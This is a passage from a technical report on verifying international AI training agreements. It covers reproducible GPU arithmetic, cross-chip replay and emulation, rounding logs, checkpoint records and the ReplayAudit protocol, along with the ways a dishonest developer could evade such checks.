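Two features of Open-1B would matter to a state thinking of copying it. Gensyn trained it mainly with 8-bit whole numbers to save time, and its final training error was about 2.6, roughly 0.2 higher than that of the same design trained in an ordinary 16-bit format. Gensyn also describes RepOps as proprietary, so a rival state would want to inspect the kernels before relying on them, or write its own.

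### The price of matching bits

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with a well-optimised version of the same training in PyTorch, the most common framework for such work. Each server had eight H100s, and the figures are thousands of tokens per second:

| Servers | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | RepOps, 8-bit, hashing every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 40.0 |
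| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 132.7 |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 169.4 |

On one server, reproducible 16-bit training was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch. Switching to 8-bit numbers reduced the gap to 6.8 times, and on six servers it was 5.2 times. The gap was smaller on six servers because their slow network affected PyTorch more, since PyTorch computes faster and so spends a larger share of its time communicating. On a frontier developer's much faster network, the gap would probably stay closer to the single-server figure, even with many servers.

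Hashing the full training state took about six seconds per step regardless of the number of servers. This was 4.9% of the running time on one server and 21.4% on six. With hashing included, Open-1B trained about 6.7 times more slowly than PyTorch would have on the same six servers. The hashing overhead should be easy to reduce. Gensyn copies the data from the GPUs to the CPUs before hashing it, and expects to remove nearly all of the overhead by hashing on the GPUs. A treaty could also require hashes only at checkpoints. With one checkpoint every 100 steps, even the current method would add an average of only 0.06 seconds to a step that takes about 28 seconds.

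The slow arithmetic is a more serious problem. No developer would agree to spend five to twelve times as much on a frontier run so that others could check it. But much of the slowdown probably comes from making different kinds of hardware produce identical results. Cankaya notes that the fastest circuits in NVIDIA's chips, called tensor cores, add groups of numbers in an order that is fixed in the silicon and varies between generations. Software whose results must match a laptop's cannot rely on that order. Tensor cores can still add 8-bit whole numbers, because those sums are exact and come out the same in any order. This helps explain why 8-bit training was faster.

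Determinism on one type of chip slows training far less. Achanta's result suggests that even attention, previously the part that slowed most, can be made deterministic with almost no slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* reports deterministic and batch-invariant kernels for all of training and inference with "minimal" overhead. This is the developer's own description, not a measured percentage, but it covers a far larger model than Open-1B and software the company uses for its main product. A treaty that let the verifier replay segments on the prover's type of chip could therefore avoid most of the slowdown that Gensyn measured.

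### What frontier runs add

Most leading open models, including DeepSeek's, use a mixture of experts. In these models, a small component called a router scores many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. When two experts have almost the same score, a rounding difference in the last digit can send the token to a different expert, which then learns from it in place of the first.

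Xin measured how much this matters by training small models many times with the same data and random seed. In a model with experts, changing only how the work was divided among machines changed the predictions about 80% as much as changing the seed did. Changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount had the same effect. The figure was about 80% in both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so extra precision hardly helped. For a model without experts, it was 12% in 32-bit and 58% in 16-bit. Almost all the choices of expert that changed early in training were near-ties, which became more common as the number of experts rose, from 2.7% of choices with eight experts to 23% with 64.

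The models' overall quality barely changed, so a developer watching the training error would not have noticed the differences. After eight steps, the differences were about 25 million times smaller than those from a new seed, but they became large by around step 64. Honest replays of such models should therefore stay fairly close to the original run if the segments are short, although Xin's largest model had only 117 million weights and a frontier model might diverge faster.

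To detect a change of expert, a verifier would have to compare the model's weights or routing choices, not just its outputs. *Router Drift Control* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, shows that two sets of experts can give identical outputs while different experts receive the gradients.

The remedy for expert models is to remove the rounding differences altogether. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) does this for running models, but not for training them, by calculating only with whole numbers. Training has a further problem when several chips send results to the same memory on another chip and compete for places in it. DeepSeek's software deals with this by working out the order of the tokens beforehand and giving each sender a separate area. Some developers also balance the load on the experts separately on each machine. A replay then has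 to group the tokens as the original cluster did, because a different grouping changes the calculation itself, not only its rounding.

Low-precision number formats make rounding differences larger, but they do not prevent determinism. However, developers often stabilise low-precision training with stochastic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random, favouring the nearer value. DeepSeek rounds some gradients this way. The results are repeatable only if the random numbers come from a reproducible source, such as a counter-based generator. Gensyn avoided stochastic rounding by recalculating the spacing of its 8-bit values from the weights at every step, which added about 2% to the step time. NVIDIA is now promoting pretraining in 4-bit formats, where numerical stability is harder to maintain, and a reproducible version would need similar work.

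Using many chips is a problem mainly for Gensyn's approach. Its method for adding gradients between servers sends the full set of gradients in every round of pairing. With six servers this took about 3.5 times as long as NVIDIA's method, and with 1,024 servers it would need ten rounds. Google's experience suggests that deterministic training can work at large scale. *Gemini* (2023), the report on its first Gemini models, describes "fully deterministic infrastructure" for training on a large fleet of Google's own chips in several data centres.

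Among tens of thousands of chips, some will occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Deterministic software cannot prevent this, and the replay of an affected segment will not match the original. These errors are not always small, so a verifier cannot recognise them by their size. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a production-class GPU and found that only a minority of the flipped-bit errors involved a single bit. Other faults turned values into zero or infinity.

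Reinforcement learning is the least settled case. One program generates answers with the current model and another uses them to update the weights, so a rounding difference in the first changes the training data for the second. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small differences in early tokens could lead a reasoning model into a different chain of thought. In September 2025 LMSYS obtained identical training curves from two reinforcement-learning runs of a model with 8 billion weights, using batch-invariant kernels, seeded random choices, an older attention kernel and deterministic settings throughout the training software. At that point the method did not support mixture-of-experts models or splitting a layer across more than two chips. DeepSeek has since designed its kernels to give bit-for-bit matching results across pretraining,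 later training and inference for a mixture-of-experts model.

Many developers run reinforcement learning asynchronously, with some chips generating answers while others update the weights. The timing of the machines then determines which answers reach which training step and which version of the model produced them. Deterministic kernels do not control this timing. The developer can either impose a fixed schedule, which gives up some of the speed gained from asynchronous training, or record the actual sequence so that a replay can follow it.

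### Developers' own reasons

Developers already work on determinism, mainly because it helps with debugging. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, describe it as increasingly standard practice in the industry. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, engineers can more easily find the numerical cause of a sudden jump in training error if they can reproduce it. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the University of Michigan and ByteDance, also use bitwise comparison to debug production training. Google replayed computations to find faulty chips while developing Gemini Ultra, and called its deterministic infrastructure crucial to stable training.

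Reinforcement learning is another reason to build such software. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, small numerical differences between the program that generated the model's outputs and the program that trained it eventually made the model's reward collapse. Training went smoothly once the two programs' results matched bit for bit. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse, so exact agreement is useful here but not essential. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running models, also reported more stable training from exact agreement.

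Developers get these benefits by repeating a computation on their own machines, so the benefits give them no reason to make training reproducible on other hardware or to hash their training state for an outsider. LMSYS recommends its slower deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and a developer might well leave such a mode off the rest of the time. A verifier could not fix this later, because making the replay deterministic does not recover the order in which the original run added its numbers. An agreement that relied on exact matches would therefore have to require deterministic software from the first step of training.

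## Repeating a run on different hardware

With deterministic software, a verifier can reproduce the prover's bits on the same model of chip, so the simplest rule would be to require that both use the same model. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to checking answers from AI models that untrusted companies run. Each record lists the chip generation, the driver and the software version, and anyone who re-runs the request must use the same ones. A closely related chip sometimes works too. Cankaya got identical bits from an H100 and an H200, which share the same arithmetic circuits.

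A rival state may be unable to follow this rule. Export controls can stop it from buying the prover's chips, and Google trains its models on chips of its own design. A state that can get the chips may still not want to use them if it suspects that the prover's government influences their designer, because the chips might falsely report a match. It would rather replay the run on hardware it chose itself, but then even an honest run will usually give different bits.

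### What changes from chip to chip

The main differences are in the tensor cores (AMD calls them matrix cores), which multiply matrices. One instruction multiplies many pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. Software controls the order of the instructions but not what happens inside each one.

Chip makers seldom document that inner arithmetic. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked it out for eleven NVIDIA chips by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. The circuit lines up a group of products with the largest one, cuts off every digit beyond a certain binary place, and adds the rest in one operation. The size of the group and the number of places depend on the chip and the number format:

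| Chips | Input format | Products added at once | Binary places kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 16-bit | 8 | 24 |
| H100, H200, B200 | 16-bit | 16 | 25 |
| L40S | 8-bit | 16 | 13 |
| H100, H200 | 8-bit | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 32 | 25 |

One extra binary place can change a result from zero to nearly the correct value. Suppose the four products are 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001, which sum to about 0.002. The leading binary digit of 65,504 is worth 32,768. A circuit that keeps 24 places below that digit drops anything smaller than about 0.00195, so it loses both small products and returns 0. With 25 places, the limit is about 0.00098, so each small product is truncated to 0.00098 and the total is 0.00195.

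*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports 0 on an L40S, as expected, but 0.0020 on an A100, where its own reconstruction of the chip predicts 0. An H100 should give 0.0020.

AMD's chips do arithmetic differently from NVIDIA's and from each other. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) found that the MI100 adds four 16-bit products exactly and then rounds to the nearest value, whereas NVIDIA's circuits cut digits off. Unlike the MI100, AMD's next generation treats the tiniest 16-bit numbers as zero. The paper concludes that matching results across devices "cannot be achieved by software control".

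Chips also approximate special functions in different ways. Training needs exponentials, square roots and reciprocals, which NVIDIA's chips calculate quickly using built-in tables. Cankaya found that these results can be off by up to two units in the last digit. The common standard for computer arithmetic does not require exact results for functions such as the exponential, so each maker can choose its own approximation. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) includes a short program, using division and a remainder function, whose result was about 8% larger on AMD's platform than on NVIDIA's.

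Chips with the same arithmetic circuits can still produce different results, because NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, may choose a different kernel for each. The A100 and L40S use the same 16-bit tensor-core arithmetic, yet Cankaya got different results from them with the same language model and input. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100. All seven gave the same bits on all three chips with custom kernels, but none did with cuBLAS.

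Software can therefore remove some of the differences, and Gensyn's RepOps removes the rest by using only operations that every chip performs identically. This restriction made training at least five times slower, so researchers have looked for ways to let the prover keep more of its usual arithmetic.

### Following the prover's rounding

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) set out to let a customer have a model's training checked on another company's GPUs. To measure the effect of hardware differences, they first trained a small image model on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. The three copies had accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%.

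Hardware differences first appear in the last digits, so their remedy is to round those digits off. The trainer calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after every layer, which removes nearly all the differences. The exceptions are values almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, which can round differently on different hardware and make the two runs diverge. With whole numbers, for example, one GPU might calculate 2.4999 and round it to 2, while another calculates 2.5001 and rounds it to 3.

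The trainer therefore keeps a log of its rounding decisions, and the auditor copies them. In the example, the log entry is "down", so the auditor also rounds to 2. Copying every decision would cause new errors, however. If the trainer has 2.9999 and the auditor has 3.0001, both round to 3, but the trainer rounded up. An auditor who copied "up" would get 4. The trainer avoids this by logging a direction only if the value is far enough from the number it rounds to:

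$$|x - \text{round}(x)| > \tau$$

Otherwise it logs "ignore". Srivastava and colleagues found that a threshold $\tau$ slightly above a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers was enough. With this log, every pairing of the three GPUs produced identical weights for both the image model (23 million weights) and a version of GPT-2 (117 million).

Rounding and logging added a moderate amount of time to each step. A GPT-2 step rose from 8 seconds to 11 for the trainer and 13.5 for the auditor, and an image model step rose from 24 seconds to 28 and 31. A cryptographic proof of training would spare the auditor from re-running anything, but it was far slower. In work that Srivastava and colleagues cite, one step of a small image model took 22 minutes with such a proof, while their own method took 6 seconds on a comparable task.

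Storage is a bigger problem. Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte. After further compression, the log took about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for the image model. Each GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, so the log took about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would have produced about 16 petabytes of logs, and a larger model usually has more values to log per token.

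The auditor used almost none of this, correcting only 20 to 25 values per step. Nobody can yet predict which values will need correcting. A prover whose software is deterministic on its own chips might avoid the problem by re-running only the segments that the verifier draws and writing the log during the re-run.

The method's need for high precision would be the main obstacle to using it on a frontier run. Developers use 16-bit and smaller formats because AI chips process them much faster, and some chips have no fast circuits for anything larger. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) notes that Huawei's Ascend 910A has no 32-bit matrix units, so software has to emulate each 32-bit multiplication with three 16-bit ones, which cuts the chip's peak speed to a third. The method would also have to be extended to training on many chips at once, which Srivastava and colleagues left to future work.

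The log gives a dishonest prover some freedom. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can work out which values lie close enough to halfway for the auditor to accept rounding in either direction. Twenty such values allow about a million combinations, and the prover could pick the one whose result it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to plant a particular backdoor. Changing the type of GPU moved the final weights about 120 times less than changing the order of the data did. But those differences arose by accident, and a prover would choose them deliberately.

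### Imitating the prover's chip

A verifier can also write software that exactly reproduces the prover's arithmetic, so the prover can train as usual. Hawkeye does this for the GPU's tensor cores on an ordinary processor (CPU). The verifier only has to know which GPU the prover used.

Badash and colleagues first had to find out which numbers a tensor core adds together. They gave a subset of the products in a sum large values that cancel out, and made all the other products tiny. If the chip adds the subset by itself first, the large values cancel before the tiny products are added, and the answer is the same as if the subset had been zero. If the chip adds the subset together with the tiny products, it cuts off digits of the tiny products and the answer changes.

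Testing every subset showed that an A100-generation chip adds the first eight of 16 products to the running total, then adds the other eight to the result. An H100 adds all 16 at once. Other tests showed how many digits the chip keeps and how it rounds.

The resulting simulator matched the real chips in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Badash and colleagues also report perfect matches for 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. They used their own kernels in the tests and left attention, complete models and multi-chip training to later work.

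Cankaya extended the idea from single multiplications to a language model. Ordinary inference software produces the same bits every time if the chip model, batch size and other settings are fixed, so a program given all of these settings can in principle predict the output. Cankaya wrote one that runs entirely on CPUs and applied it to Qwen 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights.

The emulator reproduces the prover's calculation at three levels:

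- **Tensor cores.** It follows the published models of each chip's arithmetic.
- **Special functions.** Cankaya ran NVIDIA's approximations on every possible input and saved the answers. The table for one exponential function takes up 4 gigabytes.
- **Kernels.** The emulator adds partial results in the same order as the GPU's software. It also copies the compiler's choices about when to merge a multiplication and an addition.

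On an A100, the emulator predicted every bit of a complete forward pass (the calculation that turns an input text into predictions) for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. It also matched the model's attention block at 4,000 tokens. On the L40, L40S and H100, the exact matches cover only the feed-forward layers, the other main type of block.

All these matches are with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source kernels. cuBLAS is closed-source, so Cankaya had to query it for the kernel it would use for each matrix shape and catalogue the results. This worked except for one family of kernels on the H100. With an input of 100 tokens, the emulator got 38% of the values wrong in a single multiplication that used one of those kernels.

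An exact prediction can expose changes that differences between hardware would otherwise hide. When Cankaya checked A100 results by re-running them on an H100, a false batch size altered the results no more than the change of chip did. A prover could hide extra work by adding it to the batch without declaring it. With the emulator, the verifier knows what the A100 should have produced and can compare the bits directly.

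### From inference to a training segment

Cankaya's evidence is about inference, but a training step has three more stages, the first of which is the backward pass. The prover would have to replace any backward-pass kernels that use atomic adds, which Cankaya found in normalisation layers as well as in attention, and the emulator would need to model each deterministic replacement. The backward pass also has about two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, often with different shapes, so cuBLAS may choose kernels that are not in the catalogue.

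Second, the optimizer changes the weights. A typical optimizer keeps running averages of each gradient and its square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. The emulator would need to reproduce every square root and division exactly. Many developers also limit the overall size of each change, which requires a sum over all the gradients in the model.

Third, the chips combine their gradients, and the verifier would need a record of the order in which they did so. An error at any stage would carry over into every later step, so emulating a whole segment requires a perfect model of all the software involved.

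Hawkeye is also slow. Its CPU code took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, depending on the format and the chip. An H100 at its peak speed would need about 0.14 milliseconds in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly 340,000 times faster. Badash and colleagues did not try to optimise their code, and they suggest writing a version that uses whole-number arithmetic and running it on GPUs. That could let a verifier imitate the prover's chips on GPUs from another maker.

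Cankaya is more optimistic about CPUs, at least for checking inference. The paper considers a verifier who each day re-runs 3,200 randomly chosen texts of 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. This would give a 96% chance of catching a prover who misreports one record in a thousand. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three large server CPUs, and Cankaya estimates that emulation would increase this at least tenfold. At the speed Badash and colleagues measured, the same job would need about 15,000 of the desktop-class processors they used.

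Even on Cankaya's estimate, CPUs are too slow to replay whole segments of a large training run. If the prover divides a run of $10^{25}$ operations into 1,000 segments, replaying one segment would take a large server CPU about 200 years, or 1,000 such CPUs ten weeks. Twenty replays would take the 1,000 CPUs nearly four years.

CPUs are fast enough to check single operations, but the verifier must know each operation's exact inputs. It can't get these by replaying the segment on different chips, because its numbers will drift from the prover's. One solution is to replay the segment on the same model of chip the prover used, without trusting that chip, and save the inputs and outputs of many operations. A trusted CPU can then recompute a random sample of these operations. This would probably catch a chip that falsified a noticeable share of its work, though not one that altered a few operations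 out of billions.

Parties could also use a CPU to settle disputes. Srivastava and colleagues describe a procedure for two parties who ran the same training but reached different weights. Each party stores hashes of the weights at regular intervals during the run. They compare the hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With a million stored hashes, they need about 20 comparisons to find where the runs diverged. If both parties also kept hashes of intermediate results within each step, they could narrow the dispute to a single operation and repeat it on the CPU to determine who was right.

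### Other chips and vendor disclosure

The emulators cover only NVIDIA's chips. Cankaya expects the method to work for AMD's, since Khattak and colleagues have modelled three generations of them, but they had no access to the fourth when they wrote. None of these studies covers Google's or Huawei's chips, which matter a great deal for an agreement between the United States and China. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes Huawei's Ascend chips as widely used for large-scale training. Their matrix units can multiply and add 64 pairs of numbers at once in Huawei's own 4-bit format. A verifier would have to learn how these units round the sum before it could emulate them.

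Outsiders can find this out by experiment, as they did for NVIDIA GPUs, but they have to repeat the work for each new generation and they sometimes get it wrong. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) corrected an earlier finding about how tensor cores round. Khattak and Mikaitis missed one quirk of the A100 until a user of their software reported a mismatch. They tested their models on about $10^7$ of the roughly $10^{77}$ possible inputs to a sum of 16 products of 8-bit numbers, so a designer could easily hide a special case from such tests.

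Researchers have also begun to reproduce NVIDIA's closed software. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a family of cuBLAS multiplications. Their version matches the original bit for bit on the H100, GB200 and GB300, apart from a bug they found in cuBLAS. But software changes more often than chips. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%. Yang and colleagues warn that even a driver update can change the bits, because the driver sometimes does the final translation of a program into machine code.

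Chip makers could save most of this effort by disclosing how their chips and libraries do arithmetic. For each matrix instruction and number format, they would need to state how many products the circuit adds at once, how many digits it keeps, when it rounds and how it treats very small numbers. They would also need to publish the tables used to compute special functions, the rules their libraries use to choose kernels, and the order of addition in each kernel. An agreement could shorten this list by requiring provers to train with open-source kernels. The verifier would still have to test the disclosures on real chips, but that is easier than working out the chips' behavior from scratch.

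A different approach would need much less disclosure. Rhyner and colleagues make the sums exact, as Achanta does for attention, so that it no longer matters how a chip rounds or in what order it adds. Their method, CertiSum, uses a 4-bit format in which every number is a small multiple of a shared power of two. The numbers in a multiplication can therefore be written as whole numbers $a_k$ and $b_k$ times a common unit. If

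$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

then every partial total fits into the 32-bit format without rounding. In a test on an 8-billion-weight model, at least 99.2% of the results met this condition. CertiSum checks it cheaply while converting numbers to the 4-bit format and recalculates exactly where it can't confirm it. For attention and most weight gradients, it uses slower exact kernels from the start.

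With this method, 200 training steps of the model produced identical bits on an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200. On the AMD chips, steps took 12–60% longer than ordinary 4-bit training for larger inputs and up to 77% longer for smaller ones. This is far less overhead than RepOps adds, and for the larger inputs the method was still faster than the 16-bit training Rhyner and colleagues compared it with.

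Khattak and colleagues warn about sums that need rounding, so this does not contradict them. CertiSum mainly requires a guarantee from the chipmaker that its circuits leave an exact sum unchanged. Some circuits do not, such as the H100's 8-bit circuits, which keep only 13 binary places. The prover would also have to train in the 4-bit format from the start, and 200 steps is a very short run. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* describes this 4-bit format as well suited to Huawei's Ascend chips, so the method might extend to them. Until someone shows that the method works on Huawei's or Google's chips, a verifier checking a run on them would have to obtain the same model of chip or accept an approximate match.

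## What must be recorded during training

Even with suitable chips, a verifier can replay a segment only if the prover kept the right records during training. Developers already save checkpoints to recover from crashes, but replay requires more. After a crash, a developer needs only the latest usable checkpoint and can accept a restart that follows a slightly different path. A verifier may ask for a checkpoint from any point in the run, and its replay has to follow the original path.

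### Why saved weights are not enough

Even with the same data and code, the weights at one step do not determine the weights at the next. Developers of language models often use an optimizer from the Adam family, which keeps running averages of the gradient $g$ and its square for each weight $w$. With typical settings and a learning rate $\eta$, a step late in training is roughly

$$m \leftarrow 0.9m + 0.1g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999v + 0.001g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

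Suppose $m$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.25 and the new gradient is −0.1. Then $m$ becomes 0.44, $v$ hardly changes, and the weight falls by about $0.88\eta$. Someone who had saved only the weight would have to restart the averages from zero. After Adam's correction for that zero start, $m$ would be −0.1 and $\sqrt{v}$ would be 0.1, so the weight would rise by $\eta$ instead of falling.

*LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on reducing the size of checkpoints, warns that leaving out these averages can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. A dishonest prover could also tamper with the averages. Xia and colleagues took the log of an honest run, changed Adam's averages at one point and recomputed all the hashes to make the log consistent again. Their verifier rejected the log because replaying the preceding steps gave different averages. A verifier that compared only the weights at that point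 would have missed the change.

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, studied exact replay as a way to remove someone's data from a trained model by repeating the training without it. A replay had to use the same examples in the same order and groups, the same random numbers, and the same learning rate at every step. With all of this recorded, a replay on a single GPU reproduced a model with 2.8 billion weights, and its optimizer state, to the last bit. The method does not work for runs that lack such a record, because nobody can reconstruct the record afterwards.

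The record takes 32 bytes per microbatch (the group of examples that a chip processes at once), plus a separate list of the examples' identifiers. For a run of a million steps with 1,000 microbatches per step, the 32-byte records would total 32 gigabytes, far less than one checkpoint of a large model.

### The contents of a replayable log

Some entries belong in every checkpoint. Others need a new line only when something changes.

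| Entry | When to record it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, optimizer averages and step counters | Every checkpoint | The first replayed update differs |
| Random-number state | Every checkpoint, or a seed per microbatch | The replay makes different random choices |
| Identity, order and grouping of the examples | Every step | The replay trains on different batches |
| Learning rate and other settings | Every step, or every change | The updates have the wrong size |
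| Versions of code, libraries and drivers | Start, and every change | Different kernels round differently |
| Chip model and division of work | Start, and every change | The chips add numbers in a different order |
| Crashes and restarts | Every occurrence | Some computation has no explanation |
| Manual interventions | Before they take effect | An honest segment fails to match |

Good checkpoint software may deliberately leave out how work was divided among chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes checkpoints that the open Olmo models can load on any arrangement of chips. This is convenient after a failure, but a replay has to copy the original arrangement, so the log must record it separately. These checkpoints also include recent values of the training error and gradient size. If the training program uses such values to decide whether to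 skip an unusual update, a replay without them could apply an update that the original run skipped.

The software entry has to cover everything from the training code to the driver, along with the settings that make kernels deterministic, because even a driver update can change the bits of the result. A hash of the complete software image would be safer than a hand-written list. A prover could falsify these entries, but a wrong version will often cause a mismatch in the replay.

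Hardware can supply some further evidence. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents a prototype that uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The module hashes the firmware and critical system files when the server starts, then links those hashes to the training inputs and the final weights. This would help a customer who distrusts a cloud company's software. The evidence is weaker when a state owns the servers because, as Shavit notes, unlimited physical access is enough to defeat such mechanisms.

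Restarts are too common to treat as exceptions. The industry consortium MLCommons cites 419 failures during a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training on 16,000 chips. After each failure, the developer loses the steps since the last checkpoint and computes them again. The log should also keep the hashes of the lost steps. Otherwise the developer could run a forbidden job for a few hours and blame the missing computation on a crash. With these hashes, the verifier can replay some of the lost steps and confirm that they were real training.

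Engineers also intervene by hand, for example by lowering the learning rate or removing a faulty batch. Aguirre and Millet point out that competitive pressure gives developers reasons to under-report these unplanned changes. A log has to allow for them, because no developer can plan a run of several months perfectly. But the prover should commit to each change before the first step it affects. A prover that could add explanations afterwards could invent an intervention to explain away any mismatch.

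### ReplayAudit as a worked example

ReplayAudit, the system that Xia and colleagues built for outsourced fine-tuning, shows how these records fit into a complete protocol:

1. Before training, the two sides register a specification. It identifies the exact version of the starting model, the hyperparameters and a hash of the dataset. They also fix the rule for choosing which steps to check.
2. For each step $i$, the prover writes a record $B_i$, adds a secret random number $\omega_i$ and publishes the hash $c_i = H(B_i \,\|\, \omega_i)$. Each record includes a hash of the previous commitment, which links them into a chain.
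3. Every few steps, the prover saves the full training state.
4. After the last step, the prover sends a seal. This is a summary that contains the number of steps, the checkpoint spacing, the last hash in the chain and a hash of the final weights. The verifier acknowledges it.
5. The verifier waits for the next public random number, combines it with the last hash in the chain and uses the result to choose steps. It then replays them.

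The acknowledgement in the fourth stage stops a prover from cheating by preparing several seals, waiting for the random number and submitting the one whose chosen steps happen to be honest.

Each record holds the step number, hashes of the training state before and after the step, and the position of the batch in the dataset. It also holds a hash of the specification and the reported training error, learning rate and size of the weight change. Xia and colleagues tested what a prover could do with some of these fields removed. Without the hash of the specification, it could swap in a different starting model. Without the hash of the batch, it could train on data outside the agreed dataset, and without the hash of the checkpoint, it could forge the last checkpoint.

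The working prototype is simpler than the protocol. Its verifier generates its own random numbers and checks the hash and position of each batch, but it doesn't check whether the batch belongs to the committed dataset.

In separate tests, replay exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps: 900 on a model with 7 billion weights, 900 on one with 8 billion and 300 on one with 14 billion. Hashing the state, committing to the records and saving checkpoints together added less than 1% to the time per step. Deterministic kernels added much more, 13–50% for a 7-billion-weight model and up to 77% for a smaller one, with the largest slowdowns on longer texts. Newer deterministic kernels, such as Achanta's, might reduce this slowdown.

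Xia and colleagues also measured whether ranking steps by their reported figures, and sampling more heavily from the top 15%, made audits faster. They planted faults in runs of 100 steps and calculated how many samples would give a 90% chance of choosing a faulty step. They then timed complete audits of an honest run with those numbers of samples:

| Planted fault | Samples, random | Samples, ranked | Median time, random | Median time, ranked | Change |
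|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupled learning rate in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Quadrupled learning rate in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| Skipped update in 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

None of the skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so the verifier wasted most of its samples there. Even when ranking worked, it reduced time by less than it reduced the number of samples, because each replay starts from the previous checkpoint. In the first row, it cut samples by two thirds but time by only half. A real verifier also wouldn't know how many steps were false or how well the ranking had caught them, so it couldn't calculate the right number of samples in advance.

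Two features of ReplayAudit limit what it shows about treaty verification. First, it covers only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A LoRA checkpoint for the 7-billion-weight model takes up about 61 megabytes, but a checkpoint from full training of the same model would take up about 100 gigabytes. Checkpoints may therefore not be as easy to store during pretraining. Second, the auditor sees the training states and data, which a country would not show to a rival outside a protected facility.

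### How far apart to save checkpoints

*TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, puts a full checkpoint at 14 bytes per weight. The 16-bit weights used for most of the computation take 2 bytes, a more precise copy takes 4, and Adam's two averages take 4 each. A model with a trillion weights would need 14 terabytes per checkpoint, or 14 petabytes for 1,000 checkpoints.

Other estimates are close. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* gives 12 bytes per weight, because the software can recreate the 16-bit copy from the precise one. The MLCommons storage benchmark uses 15 terabytes for a trillion-weight model, including 13.2 terabytes of optimizer data. Slides published by OpenSFS (2026), an organisation for large file systems, list 18 terabytes for the same benchmark.

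Spacing checkpoints further apart saves storage but makes each replay longer. With $n$ evenly spaced checkpoints, a trillion-weight model needs $14n$ terabytes of storage, and replaying $s$ segments repeats $s/n$ of the run. The table shows this tradeoff for 20 replayed segments. The last column assumes that the original run took 90 days and that the replay computers have 1% of the original cluster's computing power.

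| Checkpoints | Storage | Share of the run replayed | Time to replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 petabytes | 20% | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | 14 petabytes | 2% | 180 days |
| 10,000 | 140 petabytes | 0.2% | 18 days |

With 100 checkpoints, an audit that replays 20 segments would take too long to be useful. With 10,000, it would be quick and would still have about an 88% chance of catching a falsehood that affects a tenth of the run. But shorter segments cover less of the run, so the chance of replaying one particular false step falls from 2% with 1,000 checkpoints to 0.2% with 10,000.

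A frontier developer could afford the storage. Baker and colleagues used a 2024 retail price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. At that price, drives for 14 petabytes would cost about $630,000, and drives for 140 petabytes would cost about $6.3 million. Servers, electricity and spare copies would add to the cost.

Developers already write checkpoints about as often as a verifier would want. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large runs that used equipment from the storage company VAST Data, an average of about 2,100 per run. One run, which trained a model with an estimated 800 billion weights, copied a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes. Each copy took 3.6 minutes and did not interrupt training. At that rate, a 90-day run would produce 3,240 checkpoints, or about 36 petabytes. The main change for the developer would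 be to keep these files instead of deleting them once newer ones exist.

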